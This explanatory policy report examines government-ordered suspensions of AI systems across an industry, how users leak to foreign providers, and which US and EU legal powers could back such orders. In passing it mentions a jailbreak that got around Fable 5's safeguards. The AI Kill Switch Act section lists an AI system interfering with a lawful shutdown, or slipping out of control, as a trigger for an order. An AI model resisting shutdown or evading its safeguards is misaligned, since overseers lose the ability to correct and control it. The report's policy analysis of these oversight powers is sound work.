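# Government-ordered suspension of AI systems across an industry, and the shift of users to foreign providers

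## What is an industry-wide AI suspension, and what is leakage?

An industry-wide AI suspension is a government order that requires every AI company under that government's authority to temporarily stop offering certain AI systems. The case for such an order starts with competition. A company that withdraws a system it suspects is dangerous loses customers and revenue, while rivals keep selling similar systems and may gain those customers. Most of the safety benefit goes to people who pay the company nothing. So each company has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would accept a suspension that applied to everyone.

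AI companies describe their own position similarly. According to Channels TV, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, argued in June 2026 that a worldwide slowdown in cutting-edge development would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times article about Anthropic staff who asked whether the company should stop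 training better models even without a guarantee that OpenAI, its main competitor, would do the same, a suggestion Amodei rejected.

These parties have an interest in arguing that stopping alone is pointless, because the argument helps a company justify continuing. But at least one critic of the companies shares their diagnosis. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race that its chief executive, Amodei, proposes to slow, and he opposes letting Amodei set the pace. He also expects the worst outcomes if a handful of lightly regulated companies keep competing for market share and investors' money.

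### How an order to everyone differs from a pause

A voluntary pause lasts only as long as each participant wants it to. Companies could try to strengthen it by agreeing among themselves, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) lists precautions for laboratories that want to make such agreements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. By the end of November he had gone further and argued that only a law would secure wide compliance, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

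An order to a single firm is binding, but the firm can still lose customers to competitors. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended both for all users, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The order did not stop competitors from serving the same customers. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers, but this was a separate decision.

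In this report, an industry-wide suspension order is a legally binding government order that requires every provider under that government's authority to stop offering a defined class of AI systems for a time. A provider is a company that offers a model or service, as distinct from the people and firms that use it. The suspended class is the set of AI systems the order covers, for example all models above some level of capability. The order takes effect for all these providers at once. Its weakness is that it doesn't bind providers outside the government's authority. An American order would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are already popular in the United States.

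### Training, offering and business use

A government could suspend the training of new models, the offering of existing models to users, or the use of models inside other businesses. These suspensions would affect users quite differently.

Anthropic's six-week delay is an example of a suspension of training, though a self-imposed one. It postpones the next model but leaves the current ones on sale, so customers have no immediate need to switch providers. The delay hurts the company later, if a rival releases something better in the meantime. Some current US proposals would make such delays compulsory. Amodei has asked Congress to bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using their latest models to train future ones. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) outlines a set of recommendations to the governor of California that includes a power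 to cap recursive self-improvement, the process by which an AI model designs its own successor.

Suspending the offering of AI systems takes away something people already use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that authorities need the means to prevent or discourage deployment when a model poses a serious danger of catastrophe. Deployment here means putting a model into use, particularly by making it available to customers.

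Business use is harder to see from outside. Many firms build a provider's model into their own software to sort documents, answer customers or write code, and the people who use that software may not know which model it relies on. If the model runs on the provider's servers, an order against offering it also stops the business use. In light of the June order, Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advised organisations to plan for a model in their workflows becoming unavailable. A government can also restrict users directly. The US Department of Homeland Security has done this on a small scale by ordering the removal of DeepSeek's technology from civilian government agencies, according to Mint's *US bans DeepSeek AI from government systems*. That order is far from industry-wide, since it covers one foreign company and part of the federal government, but it shows that a rule can bind the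 people who use a model as well as the company that supplies it.

This report mainly covers suspensions of offering AI systems and of using them in business, because in both cases people lose a working tool and have a reason to replace it quickly.

### Displaced use and the leakage rate

Once an order takes effect, the work that the suspended systems did either moves to other systems or stops. Displaced use is the use that the suspended systems served before the order and no longer serve. Leakage is the part of displaced use that moves to providers or models outside the order's reach because they are foreign. The leakage rate is the one divided by the other:

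leakage rate = leakage ÷ displaced use

Suppose the suspended systems served 100 million requests a day and the order ends all of that use. If 30 million of those requests go to foreign providers instead, the leakage rate is 30%. Some of the other 70 million go to fallback models, which are domestic models outside the suspended class and are often older or weaker. The rest are no longer made, because users do the work by hand or drop it.

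A leakage percentage depends on the total it is measured against. If the country's total AI use is 1,000 units, the same 30 units are only 3% of it, so headlines reporting "3% of AI use" and "30% leakage" could describe the same event. Growth at a foreign provider after an order is weak evidence of leakage on its own, since the provider may have been growing anyway. An estimate of leakage has to account for what would have happened without the order.

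The leakage rate also depends on whether it is measured in requests or money. Mint reports that developers pay much less for DeepSeek's models than for closed models from the major American companies. If the foreign models in the example cost a fifth as much per request as the suspended ones, foreign providers would receive only 6 units of the original spending for the 30 units of requests. Leakage measured in money would be 6%, although nearly a third of the requests had gone abroad. The money measure may be the right one for estimating lost revenue, but a safety regulator would probably care more about the requests and what they were for.

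Leakage also includes customers abroad. A German firm that replaces an American model with a French or Chinese one after an American order adds to leakage, even if the firm has never operated in the United States.

### Four routes out

How leakage happens depends partly on who holds the model. A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs only on servers that its provider controls or authorises. Users reach it through an app, a website or a connection from their own software, and the provider can cut off access at any time. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numerical parameters set by training) and run the model. According to Dawn, neither the company nor a government can take the model back after release.

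The simplest route is for users to open an account with a foreign service that remains legal at home. The American order against DeepSeek allows this, since it covers only civilian agencies. According to Mint, DeepSeek's free chatbot ranks among the most downloaded apps on Apple's App Store, and American technology companies such as Snowflake and Vercel use its models in their own services.

Users may still be able to reach a foreign service that is blocked, which is called circumvention. The user's government may order network operators to block the site, or the foreign provider may turn away users who appear to be in a given country. The provider's refusal is called geoblocking, and it usually relies on the user's internet address. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around both barriers by carrying the user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server in another country. The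 local network operator sees only a connection to that server, and the AI service receives an address in a permitted country. Some users instead go to a reseller, who buys access where it is legal and sells it on. Geoblocking also sorts users by apparent location and cannot establish their nationality, so it would have been a poor tool for complying with the June 2026 order, which was based on nationality. Dawn attributes Anthropic's complete withdrawal of the two models to the complexity of screening users.

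A firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers doesn't need an outside provider. In June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems on several benchmarks and that firms with suitable hardware can run themselves. A suspension order could still cover domestic cloud companies that host the model for others. To stop a firm from running its own copy, the government would have to ban using the model and then detect violations. The most capable models may not remain openly available. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models at the level of Mythos count as risky, China will not want them to be open either.

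Finally, a company can move the work abroad, where an office, subsidiary or contractor does it with whatever systems the host country allows and sends back the result. This is presumably the slowest and most expensive route, and mainly of interest to firms that already have staff abroad.

### Has any government ordered one?

No government appears to have issued an industry-wide suspension order for AI models as of early December 2026. Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023 and the American order of June 2026 each applied to a single company.

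In the United States, people are still asking for the government to be given the power to suspend AI systems. Fortune reports that a July open letter by staff at AI companies said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. Amodei's November request to Congress includes authority for the government to halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. However, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The bill goes much further than Amodei's request and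 proposes a permanent ban rather than a suspension.

California has the most detailed proposal for an emergency power. Recommendations to Governor Gavin Newsom, which his office released in November, would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of an AI model if they had strong evidence that a catastrophe was close or that people might well lose control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to lift it when the danger had passed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding and that the state has no such authority today. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a remedy for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, so it would normally apply to one company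 at a time rather than to the whole industry.

China has come closer to an industry-wide suspension in three cases, though none fully meets the definition. In July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba closed the personalised AI agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on the day new rules on human-like AI services took effect. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao attributed the closure to a "product adjustment". Even if the rules prompted the closures, they are standing regulation with no end date.

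More than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stalled in the streets of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and regulators responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. This kept every company from adding vehicles or entering new cities, but Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide continued their existing services. The suspension ended in July after several months, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Leakage to foreign providers could hardly occur, because a passenger in Wuhan cannot call a taxi that operates in California.

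The nearest precedent is the restriction of AI services during the Chinese university entrance examination, the gaokao. During the examination hours of 7 to 10 June 2026, the main Chinese AI services switched off the functions that read and solve photographed questions, while ordinary conversation stayed available. On the first morning, 伍 and 霍, two journalists in Shenzhen, sent Doubao a screenshot of a mock paper (*高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, 2026). On one phone Doubao replied that the function was closed during the examination, and on another it rejected the image. After the examination began, they found similar restrictions on Tencent's Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek.

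It is unclear whether a binding order required this. The South Korean newspaper 세계일보 reported in *中, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026) that platforms imposed the 2025 restrictions to meet regulators' demands and that the 2026 controls were stricter. But according to 世界新聞網's *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026), Doubao's customer service said shortly before the 2026 examination that it had not yet received any notice. The episode shows that competing providers can withdraw the same function at the same time. It reveals little about leakage, because a closure of a few hours gives most users little reason to look for a foreign service.

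## Does ordering every domestic firm to stop remove the penalty on each one?

Ordering every domestic firm to stop removes part of the penalty on each one, because none of them can take the others' customers. But each firm still loses its income from the suspended systems, and more of its customers go abroad than if it had stopped alone.

### What a company loses

During a suspension, a company earns nothing from the suspended systems, whether its customers have moved to a domestic rival, moved to a foreign one or stopped using AI. What they did matters afterwards, because customers who went without AI have good reason to return, while those who switched may have rebuilt their software around the rival's model and stay there. The penalty therefore has four parts: customers lost to domestic rivals, customers lost to foreign rivals, revenue lost from customers who go without AI, and lasting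 damage to the company's standing with investors, staff and users.

If every domestic firm has to stop, they no longer lose customers to one another, unless one has a better fallback model than the others. They can still lose customers to foreign rivals. They also lose revenue from customers who go without, and more customers will probably do so because they can't switch to another domestic firm.

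The lasting damage is harder to assess. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share listing that measures like the June 2026 restrictions could harm its reputation with customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the eventual outcome. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that such harm occurred. An order to every domestic firm would reduce some of this harm, because it wouldn't single out one company's model as dangerous and impatient engineers couldn't leave for a domestic competitor that was still selling. But investors might react worse, because the government would have shown it was ready to close the whole market.

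Suspended companies could also lose customers who had stayed with them out of habit. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the firms buying AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one model in a given month. Most of the others relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. Many of these firms have probably never tested a rival seriously, and a suspension would make them do so.

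### Four firms and 100 users

Suppose that of 100 potential users, 40 use domestic firm A, 20 use domestic firm B, 20 use domestic firm C and 10 use a foreign firm, F. The other 10 use no AI. Suppose also that users who lose their provider move to the remaining options in proportion to their existing shares.

If only A stops, its 40 users divide among B (20), C (20), F (10) and no AI (10) in proportion to their current sizes. F has 10 of those 60, so it gains a sixth of A's users, or about 6.7. If A, B and C all stop, only F and no AI remain, with 10 each, so the 80 displaced users split evenly and F gains 40.

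| | A stops alone | A, B and C stop |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced users | 40 | 80 |
| Move to B and C | 26.7 | 0 |
| Move to F | 6.7 | 40 |
| Stop using AI | 6.7 | 40 |
| Leakage rate | 17% | 50% |

The order that applies equally to every domestic firm triples the leakage rate, because users who leave A can no longer switch to B or C. The number of users who go abroad rises sixfold.

A is still better off under the order than if it stopped alone, even though it temporarily loses all 40 users in both cases. Suppose a quarter of the users who move to a rival never return, while everyone who went without a system comes back. If A stops alone, 33.3 of its users move to rivals and it permanently loses 8.3 of them. Under the order, only 20 move and it loses 5. B and C shrink in the same proportion, so A stays twice as large as either. But F keeps all 5 of the users A loses, compared with 1.7 when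 A stops alone. Including those it gains from B and C, F ends up with twice as many users as it had before the order.

This may be why a company can ask for a common rule and still worry about it. Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover its rivals too, but *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster.

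### Diversion ratios

Competition economists call the fractions in this example diversion ratios. A diversion ratio is the share of customers leaving one product who switch to a particular other product. The diversion ratio from A to F is 6.7 ÷ 40, or 17%. Authorities use these ratios to judge mergers, because two companies have more to gain from merging and raising prices when most customers leaving one would switch to the other. The leakage rate of a suspension is the diversion ratio from all the suspended models together to all the foreign ones.

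The assumption behind the 17% and the 50% is proportional substitution, which comes from the plain logit model, a standard model of how people choose between products. Each option has a score for its attractiveness, and the chance that a user picks it is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. Removing an option leaves the other scores unchanged, so the remaining options keep their sizes relative to one another. For a suspension, this gives:

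leakage rate = foreign share ÷ (1 − suspended share)

The rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.60, or about 17%, when A stops alone, and 0.10 ÷ 0.20, or 50%, when A, B and C all stop. It has to rise as the order covers more of the market, because the denominator shrinks.

Someone who loses a good coding model will look for another good coding model, whatever its market share. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) covers an experiment on people's second choices among books. Every model that used text about the books predicted those choices better than the plain logit did.

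The result also depends on how many people count as potential users. Vassallo shows that diversion ratios calculated from market shares are much too high if they ignore customers who leave the market. Without the 10 non-users in the example, leakage under the order would be 100%, because F would be the only option left. With 30 non-users, leakage would be 25%.

Asking users directly would avoid some of these problems. The UK Competition and Markets Authority asks shoppers where they would go if a shop closed. *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2021) shows that such answers measure the same thing as removing a product, provided people answer accurately. Responses to a small price rise measure something else, because the rise drives away only the customers who mind it most, while a removal affects all of them. In the paper's car-market data, the share of departing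 buyers who then buy no car is about 30% lower after a removal than after a small price rise. Evidence on how AI users respond to prices could therefore be a poor guide to how they would respond to a suspension.

Part of the result holds without assuming proportional substitution. A user who would leave A for F while B and C are available prefers F to both, so closing B and C doesn't change that user's choice. Extending the order from A to all three firms therefore can't reduce the number of users who go abroad, as long as F can serve them all. It could reduce the leakage rate if the users of B and C were much less willing to go abroad than A's. F's capacity is a limit here, because in the example F grows from 10 users to 50 at once. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that capacity constraints may restrict how much of the market one provider can capture.

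### If foreign models are poor substitutes

Suppose that users of A, B and C distrust foreign models, so that F attracts them only a quarter as strongly as its market share suggests. F then counts as 2.5 in the calculation instead of 10. If all three domestic firms stop, F receives 2.5 ÷ 12.5 of the displaced users, or 20%. F could also attract them more strongly than its share suggests, for example because few of them have tried it yet.

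| F's attraction relative to its share | Leakage rate, A stops alone | Leakage rate, A, B and C stop |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 29% | 67% |
| Equal | 17% | 50% |
| Half | 9% | 33% |
| A quarter | 5% | 20% |

Distrust greatly reduces leakage, but in every row, ordering all three firms to stop gives a leakage rate more than twice as high as suspending A alone.

Some evidence suggests that AI models are imperfect substitutes. Demirer and colleagues also used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family drew use mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies' models. Open-source models, including DeepSeek's, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept more than half of the use throughout 2025. Some use might also stop rather than move to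 another model. Fradkin found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly in early 2025 without any visible drop in the use of comparable models, so it may have attracted new work that would end if the model disappeared.

But these users chose closed models when those were available. Under an order, they would choose between a foreign model, a weaker domestic one and nothing. Much of their work also doesn't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues report that people used models near the top of the range for programming, but much weaker ones for translation and role-play. Foreign models may therefore be good enough for translation even if they disappoint programmers.

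Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, says that the quality gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and uses this to argue that countries shouldn't give up safety rules to protect a lead that lasts only months. That is a reasonable argument against deregulation, but a small gap also makes foreign models better substitutes, so more users would switch to them during a suspension. Abiri also cites a review which concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. I would not expect the effects of a suspension to be similarly small, because most environmental rules add a cost to a product that stays on sale, whereas a suspension takes the product off the market.

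### Unequal burdens

The same order can cost one company far more than another. Suppose company A earns 95% of its revenue from the suspended class of AI systems, and company B earns 10% because it also sells advertising and cloud computing. A three-month suspension costs A about 24% of a year's revenue and B 2.5%. B can keep paying its researchers from its other businesses, while A has to use its savings or raise money when investors are most nervous.

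Anthropic resembles A. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies costs of about $15 billion a quarter. Its $131 billion on hand would cover those costs for a little over two years without any revenue. But the company has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times what it has on hand, and presumably expects future revenue to pay for much of that.

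Google is closer to B. Like the other large cloud companies, Amazon and Microsoft, it also rents out access to other developers' models. If the order allowed it, all three could recover part of their losses by selling fallback models to customers who had lost the suspended ones.

The order also affects companies unequally if some have a larger share of foreign customers than others. A government may be able to block foreign AI services at home, but it can't block them in other countries. Suppose that 20% of each company's domestic customers and 50% of its foreign customers would move to foreign providers during the order. A company with 10% of its customers abroad would lose 23% of all its customers, and one with 60% abroad would lose 38%. The inequality reverses if the order covers only domestic sales, because the company with more foreign customers then keeps more of its income.

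The penalty also depends on timing, because AI models have short commercial lives. Demirer and colleagues found that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been on the market in February. A three-month suspension could use up much of the time a newly released model has to earn revenue. A competitor about to replace its main model would lose much less, especially if it could keep training the successor.

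### Companies that use AI

A suspension also affects companies that buy AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. The 2026 figure comes to very roughly $280 billion across the private sector. If these firms lose their AI tools while foreign competitors keep theirs, they may lose customers too.

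The best evidence on this comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost around 9% of their market value relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The paper used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Smaller and newer companies lost more, perhaps because ChatGPT had helped them compete with larger ones. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly.

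The 9% is too large to be the value of four weeks' lost work. For a company worth fifteen times its annual profit, a month's profit is about 0.6% of its value. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for much longer, and Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The estimate may also reflect other events that affected these companies that month, although comparing them with other European companies should remove the effects of any continent-wide events.

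*The impact of generative AI on information processing*, a later paper by the same researchers, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, comes closer to measuring work. It compares financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign analysts. Because both groups covered the same companies, changes at those companies are unlikely to explain the difference.

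An industry-wide suspension would put domestic firms at less of a disadvantage if it also cut off users abroad. Italy's ban applied only to users in Italy, so analysts in London could keep using ChatGPT. If the United States ordered its providers to stop offering their models everywhere, a German engineering firm that relied on Claude would lose it at the same time as its American competitor. The American firm would be at a disadvantage mainly against competitors that already used foreign models or could switch to them more easily. If the order covered only users in the United States, the disadvantage would extend to all competitors abroad that kept using the suspended models, as it did in Italy.

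A count of AI users would miss some of this loss. If an American translation agency stops using AI and its client hires a foreign agency that uses a foreign model, the work moves abroad even though nobody at the American agency has opened an account with a foreign AI provider.

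## What powers could a government use to suspend AI systems?

Governments already have several powers that could take an AI system off the market, but legislators wrote most of them for exports, wartime production or data protection. These powers are much better suited to orders against one named company or about foreign customers than to orders covering a whole domestic industry.

### Export controls and the June 2026 order

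The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the Department of Commerce require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Commerce usually does this by adding an item to a public control list. It can also privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

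Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered far more people. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter required a licence for every foreign national, so Anthropic would have needed one to serve a British hospital or a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Seattle. Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

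The letter could cover the engineer, who was already in the United States, because of the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, a chip company that shows a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in its California office has legally exported the design to China.

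Lawyers disagree about whether using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets back an answer, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of technology. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The essay also compares models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers the source code that programmers write but not the object code that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code.

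Commerce could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model by distillation, asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. But the rule already permits a similar risk with object code, so the possibility of copying probably isn't enough to make access count as a release.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might therefore be controlled technology, whether or not the model itself is controlled. This theory supports blocking dangerous answers. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters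 couldn't reliably block those answers, a claim Anthropic disputed.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The 2018 act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a future challenger would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

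Congress could extend export controls to remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover remote access. The bill is mainly aimed at Chinese developers who rent advanced American chips in data centres, and it was still before Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). Commerce has since issued an interim rule on chips rented through overseas data centres, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither measure would by itself make an AI model a controlled item. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew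 a rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

Even with a firmer legal basis, export controls would be a poor way to suspend an industry, because they restrict access by foreigners. American customers lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Commerce could send the same letter to OpenAI, Google and every other American provider on the same day, but a provider that checked passports could keep serving Americans. Most of the customers who lost access would be abroad, where the government can do little to stop them from switching to a foreign model.

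### Emergency and wartime powers

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, then block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can do this in a day. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act gives him no obvious power over a California company that sells AI to a factory in Ohio. It also bars controls on "informational materials", an exemption known as the Berman Amendment. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, this exemption arguably covers a model and its answers.

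The act might be more useful for limiting leakage. In 2019 President Trump used it to declare an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American information technology, and the resulting order targets imports. If the US government suspended American providers, it could try to use this order to keep DeepSeek out. The order would not apply to a French company, since France is not a foreign adversary.

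Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, examine whether the US president could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to control AI. The act lets the president require companies to prioritize certain contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In theory, the president could give scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order the others to work on something else. But no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the power over contracts to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to suspend an activity. Bullock and colleagues give September 2025 as the act's expiry date, so any later use depends on a renewal.

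The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. Bullock and colleagues mention an agreement to pause as one possible use. This would protect companies that want to stop together, but a company that refuses to join could keep selling.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to giving the government power over a whole industry. It lets the president close any or all radio stations, and some other devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, in a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues say these devices might include computers and servers, but they think the section is unlikely to be used. Its wording arguably covers only devices that can serve as navigational aids, which would make a data centre an odd target. The section also applies to equipment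 rather than to particular AI models, so closing a data centre to suspend one model would also cut off hospital records, payment systems and perhaps the fallback models that users needed.

### European Union powers

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. It can also ask the provider to reduce a risk to the Union as a whole if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. Before making a request, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can challenge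 the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission could therefore act against OpenAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral under the same article. If it acted against every provider, Europeans would have no legal foreign service to switch to. They could only get around the restrictions or use copies of open-weight models they already had. However, the Commission would have to deal with each provider separately and justify its action against each model, and the evaluations and dialogues this involves could take months.

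Data-protection authorities may be able to act faster. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a national authority can temporarily or permanently ban a company from processing personal data, as Italy's authority did with ChatGPT in 2023. In urgent cases, an authority can act within its own country for up to three months, even if another country's authority normally supervises the company. The company can appeal to a national court. But the authority must base its order on data-protection law, and a model that helps people write malicious software may still handle personal data lawfully.

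### Why not send every company the same order?

A government could try to suspend AI systems across an industry by issuing many separate orders, but evidence about one model may show little about another. In June, officials were worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, officials had reason to examine those models too, but Rozenshtein says they reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to them.

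Testing each model first would produce better-supported orders, but they would take effect on different dates. The first company to stop would lose customers to rivals still waiting for a decision, a disadvantage that an industry-wide order should prevent. Suspending every company based on evidence against one would avoid the delay but make a lawsuit more likely. In 2010, a federal judge blocked the government's first moratorium on deepwater drilling, which followed an accident at a single well.

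American courts may also ask whether Congress meant to grant such a power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision to strike down tariffs the president had imposed under emergency powers. Legion relied on the doctrine against the order to Anthropic, and the argument would be stronger against an order to close the whole industry.

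A law for industry-wide suspensions would have to let officials make a finding about a class of models, for example that all models above a certain capability can help attack power grids and that no provider's safeguards reliably prevent it. It would also have to cover domestic use and every provider that sells in the country, including foreign ones. Orders would need an end date and quick court review, because a company that wins its case after a year has already lost most of what it was trying to protect.

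### The proposals of 2026

Three bills now before Congress would go beyond existing powers, and Rasser has proposed a fourth system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) provides for emergency shutdowns. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would require a government review before release. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026) explains that the bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to outlaw superintelligent AI also includes a temporary pause.

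| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers it | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already happened | The company involved |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency, under Commerce rules | A planned release or major change | Each developer, for 30 to 60 days before deployment |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, in the law itself | Training with more than 10^25 operations | Everyone in the class, until a federal review system is working |
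| Rasser's proposal | A new independent agency | A credible, acute threat | The developer of the model under review |

The Sanders–Casar bill is the only one that would stop a whole class of AI systems at once. The law itself would start the pause, so officials wouldn't need evidence about each model, but they couldn't choose when it began. The pause would last until the review system was ready. It would apply to development, so it may not require companies to withdraw services people already use.

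The AI Kill Switch Act would create something closer to an emergency power. It would cover companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. After an incident, the secretary could order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. An incident could be an AI system's interference with a lawful shutdown, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, which wouldn't pause the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no maximum length for a shutdown.

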